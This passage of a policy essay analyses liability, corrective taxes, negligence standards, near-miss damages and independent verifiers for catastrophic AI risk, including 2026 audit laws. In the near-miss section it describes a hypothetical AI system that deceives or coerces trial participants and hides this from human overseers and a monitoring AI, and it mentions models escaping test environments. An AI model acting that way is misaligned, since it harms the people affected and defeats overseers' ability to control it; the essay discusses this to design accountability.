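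The shared probability matters more for Gans's other main result, which favours liability. He doubts that a government could in practice tax a technology merely because it might be harmful, so he also studies taxes that apply only once people know of the harm. Such a tax does at least as well as a ban on adoption, and liability does at least as well as the tax. A company that adopts an unproven technology pays no tax until the harm is known, but under liability it considers the damages it may owe later. That advantage depends on the company's own estimate of the risk, so a company that counted only a quarter of the risk would adopt the technology too readily, and one that saw no risk would act as if liability did not exist.

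A tax that covers only known harms can also push companies towards a technology whose dangers nobody has discovered yet. Gans finds that the best tax on the technology known to be harmful may then be lower than the harm it does, and sometimes zero. For a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, a tax that required proof of harm would start too late to prevent the first one.

### Taxes that correct mistakes

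When a regulator taxes a developer for the part of the developer's own loss that it overlooks, the tax protects the developer from its own mistake. O'Donoghue and Rabin study similar "sin taxes" on consumers who lack self-control and eat more unhealthy food than they themselves think wise. A tax can stand in for the future harm to their health that these consumers disregard when they buy. But people differ in self-control, so a single rate does too little for some and needlessly burdens others. A single tax rate on test releases has the same problem when developers differ in their beliefs.

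Farhi and Gabaix (2020) extended the theory of taxation to many kinds of mistake. Guerreiro and colleagues cite their finding that limits on quantity can work better than corrective taxes when some people are more attentive to taxes than others. A company would almost certainly notice a $2 billion tax bill, so inattention probably isn't the main problem with AI developers. Guerreiro and colleagues stress that the difficulty in their own model comes from honest disagreement about risk.

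The distinction affects how far the regulator should go. Someone with poor self-control may welcome a tax on unhealthy food, but an optimistic developer thinks the regulator is mistaken. Overruling the developer is easier to justify when strangers bear the harm than when the developer does. In the running example, if the developer judged its own $20 billion loss correctly, the extra care it would take would save society only about $10 million a year, so the regulator could reasonably leave that error uncorrected.

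Guerreiro and colleagues extend their model to a case where users also make mistakes, ignoring the harm a system may do to them when they decide whether to buy it. Users then pay as much for a manipulative system as for a harmless one, so the developer loses no revenue by selling the manipulative one. A corrective tax would have to cover harm to users as well as harm to strangers.

### Finding something to tax

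Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that a risk tax would be hard to apply to AI because it is much less clear how much risk a particular decision by a developer adds than how much carbon emissions add. Economists can estimate how much one more ton of carbon dioxide adds to climate risk, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular ton. To set the tax of $4 billion divided by x, a regulator would need a similar estimate for AI, of how much safer each extra dollar of care makes the system. If it knew only the overall level of danger, it could set a flat charge but no discount for care.

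Faivre and Cen reach a similar view of the measurement problem in their survey of harms that a state might tax. Utilities already meter the electricity and water that data centres use, although separating AI from other computing is hard. For catastrophic risk, Faivre and Cen call estimates of a system's capabilities and of the probability and expected size of harm "inherently speculative".

Most recent proposals therefore tax something easier to count. *Position* (2026) argues for a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, because governments could audit it with technical methods as well as ordinary tax inspections. It treats a tax on computing operations as the alternative. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists electricity, carbon emissions and computing operations as possible bases for a corrective tax.

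These proposals have other purposes. *Position* addresses economic risks such as inequality, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes penalizing inefficient computing. The American measures that Faivre and Cen describe mostly raise revenue or respond to the demands of data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Virginia's lawmakers approved what may be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

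Taxes on computing power or tokens would track catastrophic risk poorly. A company that learned to train an equally dangerous model with half the computing power would halve its computing tax without making anyone safer. Safety tests also use computing power, so the tax would make them more expensive. A tax on tokens sold to customers would charge nothing for a computer worm that escaped while a company was still testing its model. Faivre and Cen argue that if a harm is hard to reverse, the tax should fall early in the production chain. This suggests taxing training or the first release, but even a well-timed tax won't encourage care if careful and careless developers pay the same amount.

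The revenue could help pay for better estimates. Faivre and Cen report that the US federal budget for 2026 provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI systems. In the running example, the developer's misjudgment of its own loss costs society about that much each year, even with the tax on external harm in place. But a tax meant only to fund the regulator could be far smaller than one meant to change developers' behavior, and money alone would not make unprecedented events easy to predict.

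Weil prefers liability partly because he expects courts to find it easier to trace AI harms to a particular developer than to trace climate damage to a particular emitter. Liability also avoids the need for a tax base, but someone still has to estimate how much each precaution reduces the risk, and this is no clearer when the developer does it instead of the regulator. The developer knows its own system better, but if it is optimistic about the risk, it will still take too little care. Weil accepts that any programme to reduce AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on an estimate of how large the risk is. He argues that a jury could estimate it better than a regulator, because by then a system would have failed and the way it failed would show how dangerous it was.

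## Changing the damages or the standard of care

Courts and legislatures could also try to close the remaining gap without a tax. They could multiply damages to offset the developer's optimism, hold the developer to a standard of care set by someone else, or charge it for accidents that nearly became catastrophes.

### Multiplying the damages

A developer with a belief ratio of 1/4 counts only a quarter of the harm it may have to pay for. If a court charged it four times the harm, the multiplier would cancel the mistake. In general, damages of H/θ lead a strictly liable developer to minimize

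x + θp(x)(H/θ) = x + p(x)H,

which is society's total cost. In the $100 billion example, the damages would be $400 billion. The developer would then spend $2 billion on care and release only systems worth more than $4 billion a year, just as society would wish.

It would do so without knowing how much it would really owe. At that level of care, it expects to pay $2 billion a year in damages, but it would actually pay an average of $8 billion. If its system is worth $5 billion a year, society gains $1 billion a year from the release, while the developer loses an average of $5 billion.

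A developer that knows the true risk would react badly to the same rule. Facing damages of $400 billion, it would spend $4 billion on care, twice the best amount, and refuse to release any system worth less than $8 billion a year. The court therefore has to know θ for each developer it may one day have to judge. If it knows only that half of all developers are accurate and half have a ratio of 1/4, it must compromise:

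| Damages ($bn) | Care with θ = 1/4 ($bn a year) | Care with θ = 1 ($bn a year) | Average total cost to society ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 400 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |

Doubling the damages is the best single rule here and removes about half of the avoidable loss from poor care. But the optimistic developer still releases too much, and the accurate one now releases too little.

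A multiplier also works well only when the developer underestimates risk proportionally. The developer described earlier, which puts the risk one percentage point too low however much it spends, already takes the right amount of care. Doubling its damages would make up for the half of the remaining risk that it overlooks, but would also raise its spending on care to $2.8 billion.

A court also cannot collect more than the developer has. A developer with assets of $150 billion could pay for a $100 billion catastrophe, but raising the award to $400 billion would put only another $50 billion at stake. With θ = 1/4, the developer would increase its spending on care from $1 billion to about $1.2 billion. If θ were 1/100, the right damages would be $10 trillion, and no award would influence a developer that saw no risk at all.

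American law is another obstacle, because damages that exceed the harm are usually punitive damages, which require malice or recklessness. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Weil describes recklessness as roughly equivalent to gross negligence, meaning very unreasonable conduct. A developer that honestly believes its system is safe may not meet that description, even though the multiplier is meant to correct this kind of mistake.

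### Damages as a bargain between people who disagree

Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, also recommends damages above the harm when the injurer is more optimistic than the victim. He assumes that both sides hold reasonable beliefs given the evidence and looks for the rule they would choose if they could bargain beforehand, so his argument has little to do with correcting mistakes. An extra dollar of damages is worth more to a victim who thinks an accident is likely than it costs an injurer who thinks it is unlikely, so both can gain by agreeing to it. If the injurer is more pessimistic than the victim, the same reasoning supports damages below the harm.

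Suppose that in the running example the victims hold the reference estimate and the developer owes damages of D. The total cost, as the two sides see it, is

x + p(x)H − (1 − θ)p(x)D.

The last term is the gain they see in betting against each other. When the developer chooses its own care, this total is lowest at damages of D = H/(2θ − 1). For a developer with θ = 0.8, those damages are about $167 billion, although $125 billion would be enough to correct its care. If θ is 1/2 or less, no damages are high enough to minimise the total. With θ = 1/4 and damages of $400 billion, the victims already expect to gain $6 billion a year from exposure to the risk, and the two sides together would still see a benefit in raising the damages. Franzoni recognises that such an agreement can turn into pure speculation and adds a test to detect it.

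His result therefore gives a reason for high damages but doesn't identify the multiplier that closes the remaining gap. It also depends on a court or legislature being able to find out what both sides believe. And the chance of a large damages award is worth little to someone whom the catastrophe would kill.

The injurer in Teitelbaum's model, who lacks confidence in any single probability, would need a similar adjustment. Suppose a developer gives the reference estimate a weight of one quarter and the best outcome, no accident, a weight of three quarters. It behaves like a developer with θ = 1/4, so an adjusted rule would again charge it $400 billion. For a pessimist, the adjustment would have to go the other way. The court would therefore need to know how far the injurer distrusted the evidence and whether it gave more weight to the best or the worst outcome. Franzoni reports that Chakravarty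 and Kelsey (2017) extended the model to accidents that both sides can prevent, and found that a court unaffected by ambiguity could partly correct the distortion.

### Replacing the developer's estimate with a standard

Under negligence, the court decides how much care is enough, and Posner found that a developer that moderately underestimates the risk still complies. With a standard of $2 billion, the developer expects a total cost of $4√θ billion if it falls short, so it complies as long as θ is at least 1/4 (assuming it complies when the two costs are equal). Below 1/4, it ignores the standard and takes the same care as under strict liability.

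| θ | Care, strict liability | Care, negligence | Releases systems worth more than, strict liability | Releases systems worth more than, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

(All figures after the first column are in billions of dollars a year.)

Negligence still lets a compliant developer launch any system worth more than $2 billion a year, although the social cost is $4 billion. If the developer is only mildly optimistic, the harm from these launches can outweigh the benefit of better care. With θ = 1/2, strict liability would keep a $2.5 billion system off the market, while negligence would allow its release, at a net loss to society of $1.5 billion a year. With θ = 1/4, the developer releases the same systems under either rule, and negligence is better because the developer takes proper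 care.

Franzoni's method ranks the two rules the other way. With θ = 1/4, the developer and its victims perceive a total cost of $2 billion a year under strict liability with ordinary damages and $4 billion under negligence. On the reference estimate, strict liability costs $5 billion and negligence $4 billion. The choice between the rules therefore depends on whether the court should respect the developer's belief or treat it as an error.

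A stricter standard can produce less care. If the court required $3 billion in care, any developer with θ below 9/16 would not comply. If it required only $1.5 billion, developers with θ as low as about 0.14 would comply, and society's total cost would be $4.17 billion, barely above the minimum. A court that suspects many developers underestimate risk might therefore be wise to set a slightly lenient standard.

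Multiplied damages are also less risky under negligence. If a developer that fell short of the standard had to pay $400 billion, it would comply as long as θ was at least 1/16. A developer that estimated the risk accurately would still spend only $2 billion, because it would comply and owe no damages. The court would not need to know θ, as long as it set the standard correctly and judged compliance accurately. Multiplied damages would still work only if the developer had enough assets to lose. A developer with $25 billion in assets would abandon the standard if it underestimated the risk at all.

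All these thresholds assume that a negligent developer pays for every catastrophe, including those that proper care would not have prevented. A developer that spends $1 billion runs a 4% risk, and meeting the standard would only halve that risk. If the court makes it pay only for the additional risk, the developer minimizes x + θ[p(x) − p(2)]H as long as it spends less than the standard requires. Since p(2) doesn't depend on its spending, it chooses the same care as under strict liability, and even slight optimism makes it fall short of the standard. Courts may well limit damages this way because, as Weil explained on AXRP, a plaintiff in a negligence case has to identify a precaution that would have prevented the injury.

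### Setting the standard for frontier AI

The best-known test for negligence comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the injury it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that injury. In the running example, raising spending on care from $1 billion to $2 billion prevents $2 billion of expected harm, so a developer that stops at $1 billion is negligent. A third billion would prevent only about $0.7 billion of expected harm, so the court would not require it.

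Franzoni argues that courts should use the victims' beliefs about the probability of harm, averaged if they differ, because victims bear the risk that remains when an injurer meets the standard of care. He would have the law's "reasonable person" take the position of those who might suffer the harm. A developer then could not defend itself by showing that it sincerely believed its system was safe.

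Courts also look at what others in the same business do. Weil told AXRP that plaintiffs could win if, for example, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took a standard precaution and Meta did not. Otherwise he expects them to struggle, because nobody yet knows how to build reliably safe systems. Common practice is a poor guide if the whole industry underestimates the risk. If every developer has a ratio of 1/4 and spends $1 billion, a court that follows common practice will set the standard at $1 billion. Every developer will already meet that standard, so the yearly risk will stay at 4%, and victims will lose the compensation they would have received under strict liability.

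Official standards would give courts an estimate from outside the industry. Weil expects that ignoring guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, would be evidence of negligence, though not conclusive. Violating a binding safety regulation could establish negligence automatically. A court could also compare a developer's conduct with its own published safety protocols, but the developer's optimism may have shaped the protocols too.

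Ramakrishnan wants courts to make negligence easier to prove when an AI model clearly malfunctions. If a chatbot encouraged a young user to commit suicide, for example, a jury could infer the developer's carelessness from the chatbot's behaviour alone. Under a stronger version, the developer would have to prove it had taken reasonable care. He also wants the duty of care to cover some financial and emotional harms that negligence law now largely excludes, such as losses from fraud by an AI sales agent.

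These changes would help victims, but letting juries infer negligence from a malfunction could weaken the protection developers get from meeting the standard of care. If juries found negligence after every catastrophe, a developer would have to pay however careful it had been. Its level of care would then depend on its own estimate of the risk again, as it does under strict liability.

Liability could also keep an optimistic developer from discovering its mistake. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. Weil argues that strict liability encourages safety research because the developer benefits from finding new precautions, while negligence requires only established ones. But a developer that counts only a quarter of the harm also expects only a quarter of the savings from a new precaution, so it has less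 incentive to look for one.

### Charging for near misses

A near miss is an event that caused little harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, because no court could collect full damages after a sufficiently large catastrophe. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and deceives or coerces people into participating. It hides this from its human overseers and from another AI system that monitors it. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million.

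The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach its goal, and with a more ambitious goal it might have done far more damage. Suppose the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

In the interview, Weil adds that the charge should depend on whether preventing this kind of accident would help prevent the catastrophe. Suing over a failure that has little to do with catastrophic risk would encourage the wrong precautions.

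Suppose that in the running example there are ten near misses for every catastrophe, and that the court charges $10 billion for each. The chance of a near miss in any year is then 0.4/x, and the expected charge is $4 billion divided by x, equal to the expected harm from a catastrophe. An accurate developer with assets of $25 billion can pay a bill of this size. The near-miss charge alone would lead it to spend $2 billion on care, instead of the $1 billion it spends when it faces only a catastrophe bill it can't pay. (It would still lose its $25 billion in a catastrophe, so the court could reduce each near-miss charge to $7.5 billion and obtain the same care.)

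Smaller bills don't correct the developer's beliefs. If the developer with θ = 1/4 underestimates near misses as much as catastrophes, it expects to pay only $1 billion divided by x and still spends $1 billion on care. But near misses will probably soon give it evidence that it is wrong. At that level of care, the true yearly risk is 4% for a catastrophe and 40% for a near miss, while the developer believes it is 1% and 10%.

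| Chance of five years without | At the true risk | On the developer's belief |
|---|---|---|
| a catastrophe | 82% | 95% |
| a near miss | 8% | 59% |

Suppose the developer initially gives its own estimate a 90% chance of being right and the reference estimate a 10% chance. After five years without a catastrophe, its confidence in its own estimate should rise to about 91%. If it instead looks at near misses and sees them in two of the five years, which is the average at the true risk, its confidence should fall to about 65%. If it sees them in three years, its confidence should fall to about 24%.

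The developer would spend the full $2 billion on care even if it didn't change its mind about the chance of a catastrophe. It might learn that near misses are four times as common as it thought, but conclude that each was much further from disaster than the court believes. It would still expect a $10 billion bill for each one, so it would spend the full amount. Its spending would depend on how often it is billed, which it can observe, instead of on the chance of a catastrophe, which has never happened.

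But learning takes time, and the developer runs too much risk in the meantime. Over five years at the lower level of care, the chance of a catastrophe is about 18%. With ten near misses per catastrophe, the chance that a catastrophe comes before the first near miss is roughly one in eleven.

Weil told AXRP that near misses need not happen if legislation makes the liability clear, because expecting to pay is enough to make developers careful. That is true of a developer that knows the risk, but one that underestimates it expects to be held liable less often than it will be, so it needs to experience some near misses before liability has its full effect.

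### Who estimates the averted catastrophe

The $10 billion charge depends on an estimate of a catastrophe that never happened. A court can count the injured participants in the clinical trial, but the 0.2% and $1 trillion figures would come from experts. Each side would hire its own, and with billions of dollars at stake, both would have strong reasons to exaggerate. If the jury shared the developer's optimism and charged $2.5 billion for each near miss, even an accurate developer that considered only those charges would spend just $1 billion on care.

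Weil agrees that the estimate would be difficult, but he thinks a jury would have a narrower task. It would decide what risk the people who deployed a particular system should have seen at the time, not how likely AI is to cause human extinction. He expects the failure itself to help the jury but warns against reading too much into it, since the developer could not have known in advance that the system would fail this way. He also points out that regulators writing safety rules would have to decide what developers should do about the risk as well as estimate it.

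He adds that jury awards can be imprecise as long as they are not consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the average award. This holds only if the developer can pay the largest awards. Suppose juries awarded $100 billion after one near miss in ten and nothing after the others. The average award would be $10 billion, but a developer with assets of $25 billion would pay an average of only $2.5 billion and would take too little care.

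A fixed formula would make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested one in which punitive damages rise with the number of warning signs on a list. Weil considers this formula arbitrary because it weights every sign equally and many signs are matters of degree. He would welcome a better formula if juries could estimate its inputs, but he doesn't think one exists yet.

Large awards could also create bad incentives. A claimant who could receive $20 million for a $100,000 injury might seek out such an injury, and a developer facing a $10 billion bill would have a reason to hide near misses. If it concealed half of them, even a developer that estimated risk accurately would expect only half the charges and would spend about $1.4 billion on care. Weil also worries that developers might eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.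 Some dangerous systems might give no warning. He says other policies would be necessary if near misses proved unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to expect this.

Courts are unlikely to adopt the proposal on their own. They require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they have been reluctant to let those damages greatly exceed compensation. In Weil's clinical trial example, punitive damages would be 200 times compensation. Weil notes that courts have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's older proposal to use punitive damages to make up for cases in which injurers escape liability. He thinks state legislatures could remove the recklessness requirement, and that a clear statute might also ease constitutional objections by giving developers fair warning.

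Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, asked whether the proposal would work if the main problem was developers' beliefs about risk rather than their incentives. Weil accepted that liability alone would hardly worry a developer that did not believe in catastrophic risk. He proposed requiring liability insurance, so that a more cautious company, the insurer, would also have to judge the risk.

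## Independent risk assessment and who chooses the assessor

A law can provide for an outside estimate of risk, alongside the developer's own, without requiring insurance. It can have an independent organisation, called a verifier, assess the developer's safety and certify or report the result. The verifier's estimate lowers the risk only if it changes what the developer does.

### How an outside estimate can change conduct

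An assessment might simply persuade the developer. In the $100 billion example, the developer with θ = 1/4 spends $1 billion a year on care and believes its yearly risk is 1%. Suppose an assessor tells it, correctly, that the risk is 4%. If the developer gives the two figures equal weight, its belief ratio rises to 0.625. It then spends about $1.6 billion, and the actual risk falls to about 2.5%. If it gives the assessor's figure only a quarter of the weight, it spends about $1.3 billion and runs a risk of about 3%. If it gives the figure no weight, its spending and actual risk stay the same.

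Evidence should persuade the developer more than mere disagreement does, as in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. Suppose the developer is 90% confident in its own estimate and gives the reference estimate the other 10%. The assessor then shows how the system could escape its test environment. If an assessor is four times as likely to find such a flaw when the reference estimate is right, the developer's confidence in its own estimate should fall to about 69%. But if the developer thinks assessors find such flaws equally often in safe and dangerous systems, its confidence should stay at 90%.

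Courts can also use an assessment. A report that identifies a missing precaution helps victims prove negligence, and a developer that ignored a written warning looks more reckless. The assessment may also help before any harm occurs, by showing a moderately optimistic developer what standard of care a court is likely to apply.

Buyers respond to an assessment mainly when they are the ones at risk. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) makes this point about Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private company whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Manufacturers pay UL for testing, yet the tests stay rigorous because the person a faulty toaster might burn is usually the one who bought it. An AI developer's customers have less reason to insist on a strict assessor because much of the risk falls on people who aren't customers.

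Finally, the law can attach a duty to the assessor's finding, for example by requiring any developer whose assessed risk exceeds 2% a year to reduce it to that level. The developer's own estimate would then affect only whether it obeys. With θ = 1/4, it obeys if it expects refusal to cost more than the $0.5 billion a year it thinks it would lose by taking the extra care. Without such a duty, a firmly optimistic developer can disagree with the report and keep running a 4% risk.

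### What the assessor does

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on the most powerful AI models, describes an assessor's work in some detail. It would require developers to retain a licensed verifier if, over the past three years, they have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

The bill entitles the verifier to access the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. It covers models used only internally as well as released ones, because accidents like the escaped computer worm do their damage before any release. The developer may impose reasonable security rules to protect its trade secrets, but the verifier must describe in its report any material limit on what it could examine.

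An assessor applying for a licence must explain which tests and measurements it will use and how it will keep them up to date as models change. The assessor examines the developer's safety framework (its written procedures for managing catastrophic risk), its management and monitoring, and how well the developer has handled the risks it has detected. Testing the current system gives only one point on the curve p(x). To advise on care, the assessor must also estimate how much further precautions would reduce the risk.

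The assessor should then state its estimate and its uncertainty. Suppose it thinks yearly risks of 1%, 3% and 8% are equally likely. The middle figure is 3%, but expected harm depends on the average, which is 4%. Reporting only the middle figure would understate expected harm by a quarter, and reporting only "adequate" would hide the possibility of 8%. The bill calls for a detailed judgment of adequacy, but the required contents of a report don't include a probability.

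The verifier must send each report to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, so the developer can't hide an unfavorable one. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact material to protect, among other things, trade secrets, cybersecurity and its own methods of preventing harm, but it must explain each kind of redaction. The Under Secretary can review redactions that seem too broad.

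Finally, the developer has 14 days to describe how it is responding to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier then has a week to judge whether the response is adequate. The verifier must report at least every six months, and must file a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that new information means an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. By contrast, a yearly certificate could stay in force long after the developer had changed the model it described.

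### When the developer picks the assessor

Once an assessment has consequences, the developer has a reason to care who makes it. Suppose five honest assessors give estimates of 0.25, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.75 times the reference estimate. Their average equals the reference estimate. If the law requires the developer to take the amount of care that its assessor's estimate implies, a developer free to choose will hire the assessor with the lowest estimate and spend $1 billion, the same amount it would have spent based on its own estimate.

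| How the assessor is chosen | Care ($bn a year) | Total cost to society ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer picks the lowest estimate | 1 | 5 |
| Random assignment, on average | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| All five assess and the average counts | 2 | 4 |

The figures leave out the assessors' fees. Choosing the assessor with the lowest estimate resembles the winner's curse among developers, because the lowest of several estimates is the one that counts. This happens even if every assessor is honest. If the developer also pays the assessor, the problem gets worse, because assessors then have a reason to lower their estimates to win its business.

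Credit-rating agencies are the usual example of the danger in letting companies choose their own assessors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A high rating attracted investors and let banks hold less capital against the security, so issuers had much to gain by looking for the agency that would rate them most favorably. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, had given its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that had received its top rating that year.

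Ratings shopping probably doesn't explain all those downgrades. The agencies also all misjudged how far house prices could fall nationwide, and an agency with no financial conflict of interest could have made the same mistake. Changing how assessors are chosen helps with errors that vary between assessors, but not with errors they all share.

Weil argues that proposals for AI verifiers repeat the rating agencies' conflict of interest. Under these proposals, whose supporters include the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls the idea "regulatory markets", and the policy writer Dean Ball, the state sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private verifiers, which compete for developers' business. Competition is supposed to improve the verifiers' methods, but Weil expects it to make them lenient, because they depend on repeat business from the developers they assess. He thinks the problem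 is worse if a certificate also protects the developer from lawsuits, because the developer then has a reason to do whatever earns the certificate instead of looking for any precaution worth its cost.

Supporters such as Fathom, a nonprofit that turned Ball's version into model legislation, reply that the state can revoke the licence of a verifier that is too lenient. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes while remaining free to improve their tests. Weil answers that if a regulator could second-guess verifiers' technical judgments and withstand pressure from powerful companies, there would be much less reason to use verifiers.

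His answer is too strong if checking a sample of assessments takes less expertise than making all of them. But if the regulator waits for a disaster before revoking, the punishment may not come for years, even if the system is dangerous. The threat of revocation, like liability, also works only to the extent that the verifier expects to be proved wrong, so a verifier that shares the developer's optimism won't take it seriously. Weil would rather have an insurer assess the risk, because an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates it.

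### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors. Gujarat already required certain industrial plants to submit yearly pollution audits, and each plant hired its own private auditor.

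Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers put about half of 473 plants under different rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones. They randomly assigned auditors to the first group and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, a check known as back-checking. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on the accuracy of their reports.

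Under the old rules, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while back-checks found that 59% did. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reductions came from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

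The experiment supports Weil's diagnosis, since the auditors had been reporting what their clients wanted to hear. It also counts against his view that policing private assessors requires a regulator able to do their work. Gujarat's auditors reported more honestly once someone other than the client chose and paid them and sometimes checked their readings. But the researchers introduced these changes together, so the results don't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks.

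Back-checking AI assessments would be harder because a technician can remeasure a chimney's emissions within weeks, but nobody can measure a 4% yearly chance of catastrophe. A second team could repeat some tests, such as tests of whether users can get round a model's safeguards or whether the model can escape its test environment. That would expose an assessor that had skipped the tests or misreported the results. It wouldn't settle how to turn honest test results into a probability, which is where an optimistic assessor could do the most damage. Assigning assessors at random would help with that, as long as there were enough competent assessors with differing views.

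### Audit and verification laws in late 2026

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of developers of the most advanced AI. The requirement starts in 2028 and covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft adds that the auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer.

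California took a lighter approach with two laws. SB 813 creates an official status for verifiers that developers may choose to hire (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law.

| Measure | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | What becomes public | What follows a bad result |
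|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill), licensed verifier | Developer, among licensed verifiers | Not specified; presumably the developer | Summary and redacted report | Developer must respond; verifier refers imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer, as the auditor's client | Summary and redacted report | State attorney general can seek penalties for violations |
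| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Developer may pay, but not according to the result | Nothing about the individual result | No automatic consequence; courts may consider the audit |
| California AB 1405 | Normally the audited company | Audited company may pay reasonable fees | The auditor's registration details; the report goes to the audited company | Auditor suggests remedies; the law doesn't require the company to adopt them |

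All four let the developer choose the assessor and rely on rules about conflicts of interest. Under AB 1405, for instance, auditors may not review their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but the final law does not. Rules like these can exclude an assessor with an obvious conflict, but they don't stop a developer from choosing the most optimistic of several honest assessors.

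The Illinois audit is also limited to checking whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, not whether the system is safe enough. If a developer with θ = 1/4 writes a framework that calls for $1 billion of care and spends that amount, a scrupulous auditor can report full compliance even though the yearly risk is 4%. The FRONTIER Act contains a similar compliance audit for a wider group of developers and adds the licensed verifier to judge whether the largest ones are doing enough.

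The verifier tests whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. In the running example, a system worth $4.5 billion a year passes when the developer spends only $1 billion on care, because the expected harm is $4 billion. But spending another $1 billion on care would prevent $2 billion of that harm. The $3 billion system fails with $1 billion of care but passes with a little over $1.3 billion, even though its benefits are still smaller than the combined cost of care and expected harm. A verifier that applied the test literally could therefore accept too little care and too many releases, even if it estimated the risk accurately.

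An unfavorable report may also have little effect. The FRONTIER Act leaves the question of when corrective action becomes compulsory to later regulations. If those regulations treated a refusal to take corrective action as one continuing violation, the bill's ordinary maximum of $1 million a day would come to $365 million a year, less than the $500 million that the developer with θ = 1/4 thinks it would save by refusing. The Illinois maximum is $3 million for each repeated violation. Only an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce carries a penalty large enough to outweigh the expected saving from refusing, up to $10 million a day according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

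The bill does more to discipline verifiers. A verifier loses its licence if a developer it approved turns out to have controlled its risks inadequately, unless the verifier can show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, and perhaps to pad their reports with minor ones to protect themselves. The Under Secretary can also order a further assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, which would allow something like Gujarat's back-checks, though the bill doesn't require them to be random. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so a verifier that made a serious but honest mistake would risk its licence but owe no damages.

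None of this is law yet. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill entered the House on 23 July 2026 and went to committee. If Congress passes it, the bill would prevent states from imposing new audit duties of this kind on developers. The summary from Trahan's office names the Illinois law among the bill's targets.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after both chambers passed the final version on 30 August. Weil had written on 29 July that the bill had failed, but the legislative history in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that an Assembly committee had approved it on 1 July. The final version omits the protection from lawsuits that Weil criticised. An early version gave developers of certified models a defence against liability, and a later one had courts presume that these developers had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.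 Under the final version, a court may consider an audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

The law that remains creates a framework that the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls voluntary. The state has until January 2028 to write the rules for verifiers. A developer that thinks its system is safe might buy an assessment to help it in court or with customers, but it is not required to. Verifiers must report each year on their methods and funding, which may help outsiders judge how strict they are.

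Connecticut offers a somewhat larger reward for certification. According to Weil, a law enacted in spring 2026 sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. He expects developers to choose and pay the verifiers, as under the other schemes he criticises. With so few verifiers, the state could fairly easily assign them at random instead, though a small group might share the same blind spots.

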